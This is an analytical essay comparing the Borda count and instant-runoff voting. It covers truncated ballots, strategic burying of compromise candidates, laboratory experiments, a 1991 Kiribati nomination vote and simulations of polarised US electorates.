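A bullet vote ranks only one candidate. With three candidates, it is the only kind of truncated ballot that matters, because a ballot that ranks two already implies who is third. IRV needs no special rule for bullet votes, since a ballot drops out of the count once every candidate it ranks has been eliminated. Borda needs a rule for how many points the unranked candidates get.

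Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *The Borda Class*, define three ways to score a ballot that leaves candidates out. Suppose a ballot ranks *j* of the *k* candidates. The ranked candidates get the usual *k* − 1, *k* − 2 and so on. The pessimistic count gives every unranked candidate 0, as if all of them were last. The optimistic count gives each of them *k* − *j* − 1, as if all of them came immediately after the last name on the ballot. The average count gives them half of that. If a voter ranks only one candidate in a three-way race, the other two each get 0 points under the pessimistic count, 1 under the optimistic count and ½ under the average count.

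Emerson (2013), in *The original Borda count and partial voting*, favours making a first preference worth less when the voter leaves candidates out. The last candidate a voter ranks gets 1 point, the one above gets 2, and so on. With three candidates, a first preference is worth 3 points on a complete ballot but only 1 if the voter ranks nobody else. Emerson attributes this formula to Borda. He argues that if a first preference always earns full points, voters have a reason to rank only one candidate, and that if everyone does so, the Borda count becomes plurality voting.

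This modified Borda count always elects the same candidate as the optimistic count, because each ballot produces the same point gaps between candidates under both counts.

The choice between the other methods can change the result even with three voters. In a four-candidate example from Terzopoulou and Endriss, one voter ranks *a* then *b*, another ranks only *b*, and the third ranks *c*, *d*, *a*, *b*. The pessimistic count elects *b*, the optimistic count produces a tie between *a* and *c*, and the average count a tie between *a* and *b*.

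### How many bullet votes can the compromise candidate survive?

In the original 100-voter example, L has 42 supporters, R has 38 and C has 20. C wins the Borda count with 120 points to L's 95 and R's 85. In a variation, a share *t* of the voters on each wing rank only their favourite, while C's supporters still rank all three candidates.

| Scoring method | Points on a bullet vote | C's total | L's total | C leads while *t* is below |
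|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 2, 0, 0 | 120 − 80*t* | 95 | 31% |
| Average | 2, ½, ½ | 120 − 40*t* | 95 + 19*t* | 42% |
| Optimistic | 2, 1, 1 | 120 | 95 + 38*t* | 66% |
| Modified | 1, 0, 0 | 220 − 160*t* | 195 − 122*t* | 66% |

The totals in the last row are higher because complete ballots in that row give 3, 2 and 1 points. If C's supporters cast bullet votes at the same rate as everyone else, the thresholds become 36 per cent for the pessimistic count, 43 for the average and 53 for the other two.

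C's head-to-head lead over L also shrinks as R's supporters stop ranking C. It disappears when *t* reaches about 42 per cent, after which L is the Condorcet winner. Between 31 and 42 per cent, the pessimistic count rejects C even though C would still beat both rivals head-to-head. Between 42 and 66 per cent, the optimistic count elects C even though L is the Condorcet winner. For example, if half of each wing casts bullet votes, L beats C by 42 to 39, but C wins the optimistic count by 120 to 114.

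The average count stays closest to the head-to-head results. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that it is equivalent to scoring each candidate by the number of rivals ranked below them on each ballot, minus the number ranked above. Someone who values Borda because it adds up all the pairwise contests therefore has a reason to prefer the average count.

None of these bullet votes affects the IRV result, because C still goes out first and the count never reaches the wing voters' second preferences. Only truncation by C's own supporters could change it. If seven of the 11 who prefer L to R ranked only C, R would win the final round by 47 to 46.

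But IRV's protection doesn't help C here, since C has already lost. Bullet votes can make C lose an election that C would otherwise win on transfers. In the earlier election, L has 47 first preferences, C has 28 and R has 25, and C wins by 53 to 47 on R's transfers. Suppose C's supporters are evenly split between the wings. If more than 24 per cent of R's supporters rank only R, too few ballots transfer to C and L wins. Under Borda, C would still win with up to 28 per cent of each wing's supporters casting bullet votes if the pessimistic count is used, 41 per cent with the average count and 80 per cent with the optimistic count. So in this election, it takes less truncation to defeat the centrist under IRV than under any version of Borda.

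### When does it pay to rank only one candidate?

A supporter of L who thinks C is the main rival wants a ballot that puts L as far ahead of C as possible. The next table compares the available ballots.

| Ballot | L's lead over C | L's lead over R |
|---|---|---|
| L, C, R (sincere) | 1 | 2 |
| L, R, C (burying C) | 2 | 1 |
| L only, pessimistic count | 2 | 2 |
| L only, average count | 1½ | 1½ |
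| L only, optimistic or modified count | 1 | 1 |

Under the pessimistic count, a bullet vote gives L the largest possible lead over both rivals. In the 100-voter example, 26 of L's supporters can elect L this way. They reduce C from 120 points to 94, just below L's 95, and leave R on 85. If more of them join in, C falls further and R still gains nothing, so the tactic carries no risk as long as everyone else votes as before.

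But if just two of R's supporters respond by ranking C first and R second, C leads again with 96 points. Also, if the 11 C supporters who rank L second leave L off their ballots, L drops to 84 points, one fewer than R, and no number of bullet votes from L's side can then elect L.

Under the average and optimistic counts, L's supporters can't elect L with bullet votes, because R gains points from each one. If 36 or more of the 42 cast bullet votes, they elect R, the candidate they like least.

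The modified count removes the reward for bullet voting, as Emerson intended. A bullet vote helps L no more against C than a sincere ballot does, and helps L less against R. But the modified count also gives extra weight to voters who complete their ballots. Nurmi points out in *Assessing Borda's Rule and Its Modifications* that it can therefore elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who would lose to every rival head to head. The Borda count never does this, which is one of its main attractions. Suppose 35 voters rank only A, 33 rank only B, and 32 rank all three candidates, with Z first and their second places split equally between A and B. Z loses to A by 35 to 32 and to B by 33 to 32, but wins the modified count with 96 points, against 83 for A and 81 for B.

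A simpler solution is to reject incomplete ballots, as Nauru does in its parliamentary elections (Reilly, 2002, *Social Choice in the South Seas*). This prevents truncation, but a voter who would have left C out may put C last instead, which can hurt C more.

### Burying the compromise candidate

The eighteenth-century objection to Borda's method was that voters could bury a strong rival by ranking them insincerely low. Borda replied, "My scheme is intended only for honest men" (quoted in Lehtinen 2007, *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*).

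Burying C is risky, at least when only one side does it, because it can elect the candidate those voters like least. In the 100-voter example, each supporter of L who switches from L, C, R to L, R, C takes a point from C and gives it to R. When 18 of them have switched, R wins with 103 points to C's 102, and L still has 95. It takes only 13 of R's supporters burying C to elect L.

C does much worse if both wings bury C. If all 80 wing voters rank C last, L wins with 133 points to R's 127 and C's 40. L overtakes C once a little over 21 per cent of each wing ranks C last. L's supporters then get what they wanted, but only because R's supporters also buried C.

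One wing can succeed alone if the other is weak enough. Enough of L's supporters must bury C for L to overtake C, but not so many that R overtakes L. This is possible only if C's lead over L is smaller than L's lead over R, or equivalently, if L's sincere Borda score is above average. With 100 voters and three candidates, the average is 100 points. L has 95 in the original example, so the tactic fails. In the election with first preferences of 47, 28 and 25, L has 108 points, C has 128 and R has 64, so L wins if 21 to 43 of L's supporters bury C.

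A hopeless fourth candidate makes burying even safer. Suppose D joins the original example and everyone sincerely ranks D last. The Borda totals become 220 for C, 195 for L, 185 for R and 0 for D. Supporters of L can now rank L, D, R, C, which moves two points per ballot from C to D without changing R's score. If just 13 of them do this, L beats C by 195 points to 194. D only has to be too unpopular to win, and doesn't have to resemble another candidate as the clones discussed earlier did.

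### Ranking the compromise candidate first

Burying doesn't help L's supporters under IRV, because the count ignores their lower rankings while L is still in the race. But R's supporters, who all prefer C to L, can elect C if ten of the 38 rank C first. The first preferences are then 42 for L, 30 for C and 28 for R, so IRV eliminates R, R's ballots pass to C, and C wins by 58 to 42.

L's supporters have no good reply. They could try to get C eliminated by ranking R first, but at least three of them would have to do it. If exactly three did, L and R would tie 50–50 in the final round, and if more did, R would win.

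When L wins through a centre squeeze and every supporter of R ranks C second, R's supporters can always rescue C if enough of them rank C first instead. The number who must switch is just over half the gap between R's first preferences and C's. In the example the gap is 18, so ten are enough. If the first preferences were 46 for L, 44 for R and 10 for C, 18 of R's supporters would have to switch, so the rescue is hardest when the electorate is most polarised.

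R's supporters would also have to know that R is going to lose. R loses the final round of the original example by only 53 to 47, so a supporter who thinks R can win has good reason to keep ranking R first. The campaign group FairVote tells voters that under IRV they can rank candidates sincerely without worrying about who is likely to win, as Dellis and Kröger (2024) report in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?* R's supporters who follow this advice in a centre squeeze help to elect the candidate they like least.

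IRV also allows a tactic that hurts the centrist. In the election with first preferences of 47 for L, 28 for C and 25 for R, four of L's supporters could rank R first. R would then have 29 to C's 28, so IRV would eliminate C, and L would beat R by 57 to 43. The tactic would still work with up to ten L supporters, but 11 would produce a tie in the final round, and more would elect R. It takes much better information and discipline than burying C under Borda, where the safe range was 21 to 43 voters.

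### How far does the contrast extend?

The next table uses the earlier triangle of possible first-preference shares to estimate roughly how much influence one wing's supporters have if everyone else votes sincerely. It shows the fraction of the triangle where they could change the result against C or in C's favour. As before, the sincere rankings are assumed to put C second for all wing voters and to divide the second places of C's supporters evenly.

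| | IRV | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| C wins when everyone is sincere | 41.7% | 60% |
| C wins, but the larger wing could defeat C | 2.8% | 22.9% |
| C loses, but the smaller wing could elect C | 8.3% | 13.3% |

Under IRV, the larger wing can overturn a win for C only if C has less than a third of first preferences. Under Borda, it can do so whenever L's score is above average and L has enough supporters to close the gap. If we exclude the elections that the larger wing could overturn, C wins about 39 per cent of the triangle under IRV and 37 per cent under Borda, so Borda's advantage for C depends largely on the larger wing not voting strategically.

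The smaller wing can help C under both rules by ranking C, its second choice, first. The table shows that this could rescue C in a larger area under Borda than under IRV, and that the Borda area includes some elections in which L has an outright majority. So insincere voting doesn't always hurt the compromise candidate under Borda and help under IRV. In the triangle, though, there are more opportunities to hurt C than to help C under Borda, and the reverse is true under IRV.

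The areas are not probabilities, and a polarised electorate falls in a part of the triangle that is unfavourable for Borda. If C has 10 per cent of first preferences, C wins the sincere Borda count whenever L has between 37.5 and 52.5 per cent. C is safe from burying by a single wing only when L has between 42.5 and 47.5 per cent, a third of that range. The fraction is the same whenever C has less than 40 per cent.

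Simulations also show fewer opportunities for insincere voting under IRV. Dellis and Kröger cite 1980s work by Chamberlin and colleagues that compared incentives for insincere voting under IRV, Borda and other rules, and they summarise the literature as finding fewer opportunities and weaker incentives under IRV than under several alternatives. However, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, implies that with three or more candidates, every rule that doesn't simply follow one voter's ballot will sometimes reward an insincere vote.

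### What do voters do in the laboratory?

The opportunity to gain by leaving candidates out or ranking them insincerely matters only if voters notice and use it. Laboratory experiments can test whether they do, because researchers pay participants according to who wins and so know everyone's true preferences.

*An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues, 1996) put participants into groups of 14. Four voters earned most if Orange won and next most if Green won, four preferred Green and then Orange, and six preferred Blue. Blue was a Condorcet loser, since eight of the 14 voters preferred each opponent to Blue. If everyone ranked sincerely and Blue's supporters split their second places evenly, Borda would give Orange and Green 15 points each and Blue 12. But two of the eight majority voters, one from each camp, could create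 a three-way tie by burying their second choice below Blue, and if a third did the same, Blue would win.

Each group voted eight times, and there were 96 Borda elections. Without opinion polls, the majority voters cast sincere ballots 72 per cent of the time and buried their second choice 19 per cent of the time. With polls, the figures were 76 and 14 per cent. Another 7 or 8 per cent of their ballots ranked their second choice first. Burying was more common when Blue had trailed in the previous poll or election, as one would expect of voters who understood the danger. Blue won 10 per cent of the Borda elections without polls and 11 per cent with them, counting ties as partial wins, compared with 26 and 20 per cent under plurality.

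This electorate has no compromise candidate between two wings, so the results don't apply directly here, but they suggest how much burying to expect from voters who know everyone's preferences and have time to learn. If 19 per cent of each wing buried C in the 100-voter example, C would still win, but only by about 105 points to 102.

*(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* (Kube and Puppe, 2008) studies a situation closer to that of a compromise candidate. Its 144 main participants voted on four options in committees of three, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place. The members' preferences were as follows:

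| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
| B | *b* | *a* | *c* | *d* |
| C | *c* | *b* | *a* | *d* |

Option *b* is everybody's first or second choice and beats every other option head to head. With sincere ballots it wins with 10 points, against 9 for *a* and 8 for *c*. Member A, the only one who knew the others' preferences, could elect *a* by ranking *b* last and moving the unpopular *d* up to second. This is the same tactic as ranking L, D, R, C in the example with a hopeless fourth candidate.

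When the A members knew the others' preferences but not their votes, only 11 per cent in one version of the experiment and 17 per cent in another cast a ballot that would have elected *a* if the others had voted sincerely. In each version, 47 per cent instead ranked *b* first, and many said they wanted to avoid ending up with their third or fourth choice. When the A members saw the others' votes before choosing and could change the result in their own favour, 50 and 52 per cent did so.

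Kube and Puppe treat the figure of about half as an upper limit for real elections, where voters know less. That seems reasonable for individuals who work out their own tactics, but less so if a party does the calculation centrally and tells its supporters how to rank the candidates. Still, uncertainty led many voters in the experiment to support the compromise option more strongly than they would have on a sincere ballot, which gives reason to doubt the usual assumption that informed Borda voters will bury it.

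How much voters like their second choice also affects whether they rank candidates insincerely. Mata Pérez and Laruelle, in *Preference Intensity in Positional Voting*, found that manipulation became less common as second place earned more points, and as participants were paid more if their second choice won. A compromise candidate whom both wings find nearly as good as their own is thus less likely to be buried than one they merely tolerate. The results were less favourable to Borda in Bassi's (2015) *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, which compared it with plurality and approval voting, in which voters may support as many candidates as they like. Plurality produced the most sincere votes and the most votes that were the best response to the situation, and Borda produced the fewest of both.

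Dellis and Kröger tested IRV and Borda on the same people. Participants saw the ballots of computerised voters before casting their own, so they didn't have to guess how others would vote. Participants found the best ballot less often under IRV than under Borda, and practice improved their Borda voting but not their IRV voting. On average, they would have earned more under IRV by submitting the ballots they had cast under Borda.

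Few of the IRV ballots were sincere, however. Many participants reversed their top two candidates, which Dellis and Kröger call "Lifting", and they did this more under IRV than under Borda. Lifting can rescue C from a centre squeeze. If just over a fifth of all voters in the 100-voter example reversed their top two, including C's own supporters, C would pass R, survive the first round and win. The participants used Lifting as a rule of thumb in a complicated situation, so it could help a centrist even when nobody has calculated that it will.

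Earlier evidence is less favourable to this idea. In *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, Van der Straeten and colleagues (2010) gave participants single-peaked preferences and included IRV, which they called the single transferable vote. They concluded that voters behave strategically when the calculation is easy enough, but vote sincerely under IRV. If real voters do the same, a squeezed centrist can't count on strategic votes from R's supporters.

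### A coordinated vote in Kiribati

Organised insincere voting under Borda has occurred in the Pacific republic of Kiribati. Parliament chooses the presidential candidates, and voters then elect one of them by plurality. When more than three members want to stand, every member of parliament ranks four of them, giving 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the four with the most points go forward. Anyone left off a ballot gets no points from it.

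In 1991 the first president had served the maximum three terms, and eight members sought nomination. Reilly gives the full vote, drawing on a study by Howard Van Trease.

| Candidate | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke Boanareke | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Beniamina Tinga | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
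| Teburoro Tito | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Tabwea Teitiniman | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Tewareka Tentoa | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

The government and a group of independents had agreed to exchange preferences. They gave their top points to their own leaders, Teannaki and Teiwaki, and, judging by the pattern of votes, most ranked Boanareke and Tinga second and third and the ally's leader fourth. This kept out Tito, the opposition leader, who had ten first preferences. Boanareke and Tinga, who had none, took the last two places. They went home to their islands without campaigning and together won less than 10 per cent of the national vote, and Teannaki became president.

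Tito and Tentoa were popular across the country, and their exclusion surprised many voters. There is no evidence that either was the centrist, though, and a contest for four places differs from one for a single winner. Boanareke's totals look just like a compromise candidate's, with no first preferences and many second and third ones. More generally, the Borda count can't distinguish a candidate whom many voters find acceptable from one they rank high because the candidate is harmless.

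Reilly thinks such manipulation is a practical danger in small committees but unlikely in mass elections, where large numbers of voters would need detailed information and coordination. He found no sign of it in Nauru's general elections, but little evidence of its absence either. Nauru also has no formal parties, which elsewhere are the organisations best placed to coordinate voters.

### Can insincere voting make the result better?

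Lehtinen defends Borda on different grounds, arguing that strategic voting tends to improve the result. He measures a result by adding up every voter's utility, or satisfaction with the winner. A rule's "utilitarian efficiency" is the percentage of simulated elections in which it elects the candidate with the highest total.

Each of Lehtinen's simulated elections has 201 voters and three candidates. Voters receive imprecise information about the candidates' likely Borda scores, as they might from polls, and weigh the possible gain from an insincere ballot against the possible loss. They may rank their second choice last if they dislike that candidate and expect a close race between their top two. They may rank their second choice first if they like that candidate and think their favourite can't win. Lehtinen ran 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions, and strategic voting raised utilitarian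 efficiency in nearly all of them.

This happens because insincere ballots can reflect how strongly voters feel. A sincere ballot gives the second choice one point whether the voter loves or barely tolerates that candidate. If voters bury candidates they barely tolerate and promote ones they like, widely liked candidates gain more from strategic voting than they lose. Lehtinen calls this counterbalancing, and it works even when information is poor or some groups of voters stay sincere.

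If voters value their favourite at 1, their second choice at *u* and their last choice at 0, C's total in the 100-voter example is 20 + 80*u* and L's is 42 + 11*u*. C is the better winner if *u* is above about 0.32. If wing voters value C at 0.2, L has the higher total, and burying C could correct the sincere Borda count's mistake of electing C. If they value C at 0.5, electing L instead reduces the total from 60 to 47.5. Lehtinen's argument requires that many wing voters bury C in the first case and few do in the second.

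That is plausible when people decide individually, and it fits the finding that manipulation falls as the second choice becomes more valuable. It is much less plausible when a party tells all its supporters to put C last, because their ballots then reflect the party's instructions rather than their own views of C. Lehtinen explicitly leaves coalitions out of his model. The voters in his model also ignore other people's strategies, so they can't foresee that both wings may bury the same candidate.

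Lehtinen's simulated electorate isn't polarised. Every order of the three candidates is equally likely, so each candidate is the last choice of about a third of the voters and none is a centrist between two camps. When voters could only promote their second choices, strategic voting improved the results whatever he assumed about strength of feeling, but when they could only bury candidates, it helped only if strength of feeling differed systematically between groups of voters, with some candidates much better liked as second choices than others.

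Even on Lehtinen's assumptions, strategic voting made Borda less likely to elect the Condorcet winner. He accepts this because he thinks total satisfaction is the better standard, but it is a drawback for anyone who identifies the centrist by head-to-head majorities. His result also doesn't favour Borda over IRV by itself, since he reports that strategic voting raises utilitarian efficiency under most other common rules too.

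## What do simulations of polarised electorates find?

The examples so far position a few candidates to show an effect as clearly as possible, so we can't use them to estimate how often it occurs. We can use simulations for that. A researcher decides where the voters stand, draws some candidates, works out every ballot and counts the ballots under several rules, then repeats this many thousands of times. The estimate depends on these choices and on how the researcher measures the quality of the winner.

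Such simulations go back to the 1970s. Tomlinson and colleagues cite one by Chamberlin and Cohen from 1978 and one by Merrill from 1984. One question in this early work was which rule gives voters the most total satisfaction, and Holliday and Pacuit returned to it in 2024. Researchers studying polarised electorates more often measure how far the winner is from the median voter.

### A moderate fixed at the median

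*Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* (Atkinson and Ganz, 2023) uses the simplest model. One candidate stands exactly at the median, and the other two are voters picked at random, one from each side of the median. The median candidate would beat either rival head to head, so IRV elects that candidate unless the first round eliminates them.

The effect of polarisation on the median candidate depends on which voters move. When the voters on each side are evenly spread from the median out to a distance of 1, the median candidate gets 25 per cent of first preferences on average. If half of the voters within 0.5 of the median move further out than 0.5, the average falls to about 16 per cent. But if those voters stay where they are and half of the voters between 0.5 and 0.75 move beyond 0.75, the average rises to almost 27 per cent. It rises because the rivals tend to stand further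 out, while the voters near the middle remain to support the median candidate.

Atkinson and Ganz think the first kind of change is closer to what has happened in the United States, where surveys show the middle shrinking. They also simulate two camps, each distributed as a bell curve cut off at the median, and move the peaks apart. The median candidate averages about 30 per cent of first preferences when both curves peak at the median, about 17 per cent when the peaks are two standard deviations from it, and about 9 per cent when they are three. Once the camps are far enough apart, the median candidate almost never survives the first round, so adding a median candidate to a contest between left and right no longer brings the winner closer to the median voter. If only the right-hand camp moves outwards, the left wins more often, and its winners are on average more extreme than before.

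Borda would always elect the median candidate in this model, however far apart the camps were, because that candidate has one rival on each side and neither rival can have a majority. A more demanding test draws all the candidates at random, so two or more may come from the same camp.

### Electorates built from a survey

Atkinson and colleagues ran a test of this kind for every American state. In a 2024 article from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Atkinson says they ran it because advocates were making claims for IRV that lacked evidence and often contradicted long-established research on voting.

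They built their electorates from answers to the Cooperative Election Study's questions about party. They divided a line from −0.5 to 0.5 into five equal segments. Strong Democrats went into the leftmost segment, weaker Democrats and people who leaned Democratic into the next, and people with no leaning into the middle. Republicans were arranged the same way on the right. For each state they generated 100,000 voters in the survey's proportions, spread evenly within each segment. For each simulated election they picked four of these voters at random as candidates, to match Alaska's top-four system, and all the voters ranked the four from nearest to farthest.

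Foley summarised a draft of the results on the Election Law Blog. In every state, a rule that elects the Condorcet winner tended to produce a winner closer to the median voter than IRV did, and the gap was much larger in states with two clusters of voters. (Foley gives 250,000 elections per state, while McCune and colleagues give 100,000.) The Condorcet winner in this model is always the candidate nearest the median voter, so the simulations were needed only to measure how much farther from the median IRV's winners are.

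McCune and colleagues repeated the exercise with Borda included and different assumptions about voters. They doubted that a strong Democrat is necessarily on the far left, since some people on the far left don't identify strongly with the party. They therefore sorted people by how they described themselves, using seven segments from "very liberal" to "very conservative", which usually gave three clusters. To get two clusters, they took people who called themselves middle of the road but identified with or leaned towards a party, and moved them to that party's side. They don't claim that either version accurately represents a real electorate.

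### Three candidates or four

The next table shows the average distance between the winner and the median voter in the two-cluster electorates when every voter ranks every candidate correctly. Distances are fractions of the line's length. Each figure is based on 5.1 million elections, 100,000 for each state and the District of Columbia.

| Rule | Three candidates | Four candidates |
|---|---|---|
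| Condorcet | 0.124 | 0.101 |
| IRV | 0.144 | 0.142 |
| Borda | 0.149 | 0.122 |
| Plurality | 0.180 | 0.197 |

The Condorcet row gives the smallest average that any rule could achieve with these candidates. With three candidates, IRV exceeds this minimum by 0.020 and Borda by 0.025, so IRV is slightly better. With four, IRV exceeds it by 0.041 and Borda by 0.021.

The reversal comes from where the centrist stands among the candidates. A centrist with a rival on each side always wins under Borda but may be eliminated under IRV. If both rivals are on the same side, the centrist has a majority of first preferences and wins under IRV, but the middle candidate may win under Borda, as in the lopsided field discussed earlier. With three candidates and complete ballots, these are the only cases in which either rule fails to elect the centrist.

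For example, suppose the left camp has one candidate, A, and the right camp has two, B and the more extreme C. A is nearest the median voter in the first electorate below, and B is nearest in the second.

| Ballot | First electorate | Second electorate |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 52 | 48 |
| B, C, A | 28 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 32 |
| IRV winner | A | C |
| Borda winner | B | B |

Borda elects B in both electorates, with 128 points to A's 104 in the first and 120 to A's 96 in the second, but B is the right winner only in the second. IRV elects the right winner in the first electorate. In the second, it eliminates B, and C beats A by 52 to 48.

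Candidates are drawn at random, so in a symmetric electorate each of the centrist's rivals is equally likely to be to the left or the right. All the rivals are on the same side half the time with three candidates and a quarter of the time with four. The weaknesses of the two rules therefore appear about equally often in three-candidate elections, and their averages are close. With a fourth candidate, the one-sided fields in which Borda is most likely to fail to elect the centrist are half as common, and there are more rivals to split the centrist's first preferences under IRV.

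The difference also varies by state. In Michigan, where the two camps are almost equal in size, the four-candidate averages are 0.159 for Borda and 0.189 for IRV. In Vermont, where liberals are the much larger camp, the averages are nearly the same, at 0.064 for Borda and 0.067 for IRV.

### Incomplete ballots, abstention and mistakes

McCune and colleagues then changed the voters' behaviour in five ways:

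- **Truncation by distance.** Voters leave out any candidate further away than 0.37 with three candidates, or 0.26 with four.
- **Random truncation.** About a third of voters, picked at random, rank only their favourite. With four candidates, another fifth rank only two.
- **Abstention.** People vote only if some candidate is within 0.14 of them, about the width of one segment.
- **Noise.** Each voter misjudges each candidate's position by up to 0.14 in either direction, which changes about 35 per cent of ballots with three candidates and 55 per cent with four.
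- **"Most realistic".** This combines truncation by distance, abstention and noise.

The truncation rates match those in real American elections, and the abstention rule gives a turnout of 60 to 70 per cent in most three-candidate elections. The amount of noise is a guess. These are the average distances in the two-cluster electorates:

| Voters' behaviour | Borda, three candidates | IRV, three candidates | Borda, four candidates | IRV, four candidates |
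|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, correct ballots | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.142 |
| Truncation by distance | 0.140 | 0.145 | 0.157 | 0.148 |
| Random truncation | 0.136 | 0.149 | 0.127 | 0.152 |
| Abstention | 0.185 | 0.194 | 0.158 | 0.182 |
| Noise | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.112 | 0.141 |
| "Most realistic" | 0.169 | 0.192 | 0.166 | 0.183 |

IRV is ahead in two of the twelve comparisons, one with three candidates and complete ballots and the other with four candidates and truncation by distance. In the three-cluster electorates it is ahead in another two, one with three candidates and abstention and the other with four candidates and truncation by distance. The two rules tie there with three candidates and complete ballots, and Borda is ahead in the rest.

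Truncation brings Borda closer to the median voter when there are three candidates. McCune and colleagues use the pessimistic count, which gives unranked candidates no points, so bullet votes reduce the average value of a second place. If 35 per cent of all voters cast bullet votes at random, that value falls from 1 point to 0.65. In the first electorate above, B's total drops from 128 to about 103, just below A's 104, so Borda elects the centrist. In the second, B drops from 120 to 92 while A stays at 96, and Borda no longer elects the centrist. Truncation therefore corrects some of Borda's errors and creates others. With three candidates, many fields are lopsided and give truncation errors to correct, so Borda does better overall. With four, fewer fields are lopsided, and random truncation makes Borda slightly worse.

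Truncation by distance does far more damage with four candidates because the cut-off is tighter. McCune and colleagues reduced it from 0.37 to 0.26 to keep the share of bullet votes at about a third. A liberal at −0.3 ranks candidates as far right as 0.07 under the wider cut-off, but only as far as −0.04 under the tighter one. Most voters then give no points to anyone on the other side of the centre, so a centrist loses the second places from the opposite camp that a Borda victory usually depends on. In Michigan, Borda's average rises from 0.159 to 0.221, while IRV's rises only from 0.189 to 0.201.

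When abstention and noise are added, Borda's winners are again closer to the median voter on average than IRV's. With four candidates, IRV's average distance rises from 0.148 under truncation by distance to 0.183 in the combined model, while Borda's rises from 0.157 to 0.166. Most of IRV's increase must come from abstention, because noise alone leaves its average almost unchanged. Abstention moves winners further from the median voter under every rule, probably because a camp with one candidate has fewer voters within 0.14 of a candidate than a camp with two or three well-spaced candidates, and so has lower turnout.

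Noise makes Borda perform better, probably for the same reason that clones do little harm when voters disagree about their order. In the first electorate, B wins because all 52 of A's supporters rank B above C. If B and C are close together and A's supporters misjudge their positions, some of them rank C second, and B loses a point on each of those ballots.

The differences between the two rules are fairly small. In the "most realistic" model with four candidates, Borda's advantage of 0.017 is about an eighth of the width of one segment, such as the step from "liberal" to "somewhat liberal". Among the five states that McCune and colleagues report in detail, Borda's advantage is largest in Alaska, at 0.124 for Borda against 0.163 for IRV. In Vermont, IRV is ahead by 0.002.

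These figures may also overstate how well Borda would do. The simulated voters never bury a rival. The truncation rates come from IRV elections, where ranking a second candidate can't hurt the first, but under the pessimistic Borda count it can. McCune and colleagues think that a Condorcet rule might lead candidates to encourage bullet votes, and candidates would have at least as much reason to do so under this version of Borda. If voters did leave candidates out, though, the optimistic and average counts would protect a centrist better than the pessimistic one.

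### What an average distance leaves out

In Michigan's three-cluster electorate, with four candidates and "most realistic" voters, IRV and the Condorcet rule elect winners who are, on average, about equally close to the median voter, but the two rules disagree in roughly 35 per cent of elections. IRV elects more winners who are somewhat liberal or middle of the road, while the Condorcet rule elects more who are somewhat conservative. IRV also gives far-right candidates a slightly better chance of winning, which would matter more than the average distance to a voter who mainly wants to avoid an extreme winner.

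Incomplete ballots remove most of the Condorcet rule's advantage. In the two-cluster electorates with four candidates, IRV winners are 41 per cent further from the median voter than Condorcet winners when every voter ranks all the candidates. The gap falls to 3 per cent with truncation by distance and 6 per cent in the "most realistic" model. The candidate nearest the median voter may no longer win every head-to-head count, because many ballots don't show which of two distant candidates the voter prefers.

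In that last model, Bucklin voting comes closest to the median voter in 29 states, Borda in 21 and IRV in Vermont alone, counting the District of Columbia as a state. The Condorcet rule is closest in none. Bucklin voting starts with first preferences and, if nobody has a majority, adds second preferences at full value, then third, until somebody does. Like Borda, it gives a centrist credit for being widely acceptable. McCune and colleagues warn that other realistic assumptions might restore the Condorcet rule's lead. Voters might also rank more candidates if the rule changed, but the researchers see little reason to expect this, since many voters already leave candidates out under IRV without gaining anything by it.

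Borda and IRV give much closer results when the electorate isn't polarised. *Disagreement of Counting Methods in Simulated Ranked Preference Elections*, a 2023 draft by Calia and Sivek, simulates voters who aren't divided into separate camps. In its five-candidate elections, where preferences depended on both distance and direction, the winner's average distance from the centre was 0.229 under Borda and 0.235 under IRV, compared with 0.218 for Condorcet winners and 0.290 under plurality. In separate simulations with 10,000 voters and preferences based on distance in two dimensions, Borda and IRV chose the same winner 88 per cent of the time with four candidates and 73 per cent with six.

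### How often does IRV elect the candidate with the lowest Borda score?

McCune and Wilson estimated how often IRV elects the Borda loser, the candidate with the fewest Borda points, in three-candidate elections. Their polarised electorate combines two equal bell curves centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A second version puts 60 per cent of voters in one camp and 40 per cent in the other. They also built two-dimensional electorates by drawing each voter's two coordinates separately, so voters in the polarised version cluster around the four corners of a square. For each model, they ran 100,000 elections with 4,001 voters, drawing the candidates from the same distribution as the voters. They then repeated the runs, giving each voter a 35 per cent chance of casting a bullet vote.

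| Electorate | Complete ballots | 35% bullet votes (average count) |
|---|---|---|
| One peak | 1.74% | 1.0% |
| Two equal peaks | 8.86% | 2.3% |
| Two peaks, 60/40 | 1.68% | 1.7% |
| Two dimensions, one peak | 0.33% | 0.2% |
| Two dimensions, equal peaks on both | 12.08% | 0.3% |
| Two dimensions, 60/40 on both | 0.4% | 0.6% |

With complete ballots and equal camps, the rate generally rises as the bell curves become narrower and fewer voters are left in the middle. For comparison, it is 2.81 per cent if every voter picks one of the six possible rankings at random.

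McCune and Wilson trace most of these results to the centre squeeze, as in the second electorate above. IRV eliminates B and elects C, but C has only 84 Borda points, against 96 for A and 120 for B. C gets 64 points from its 32 first places, 20 from B's supporters and none from the left camp. A has no second places, but it gets more points than C because the left camp's first preferences aren't split.

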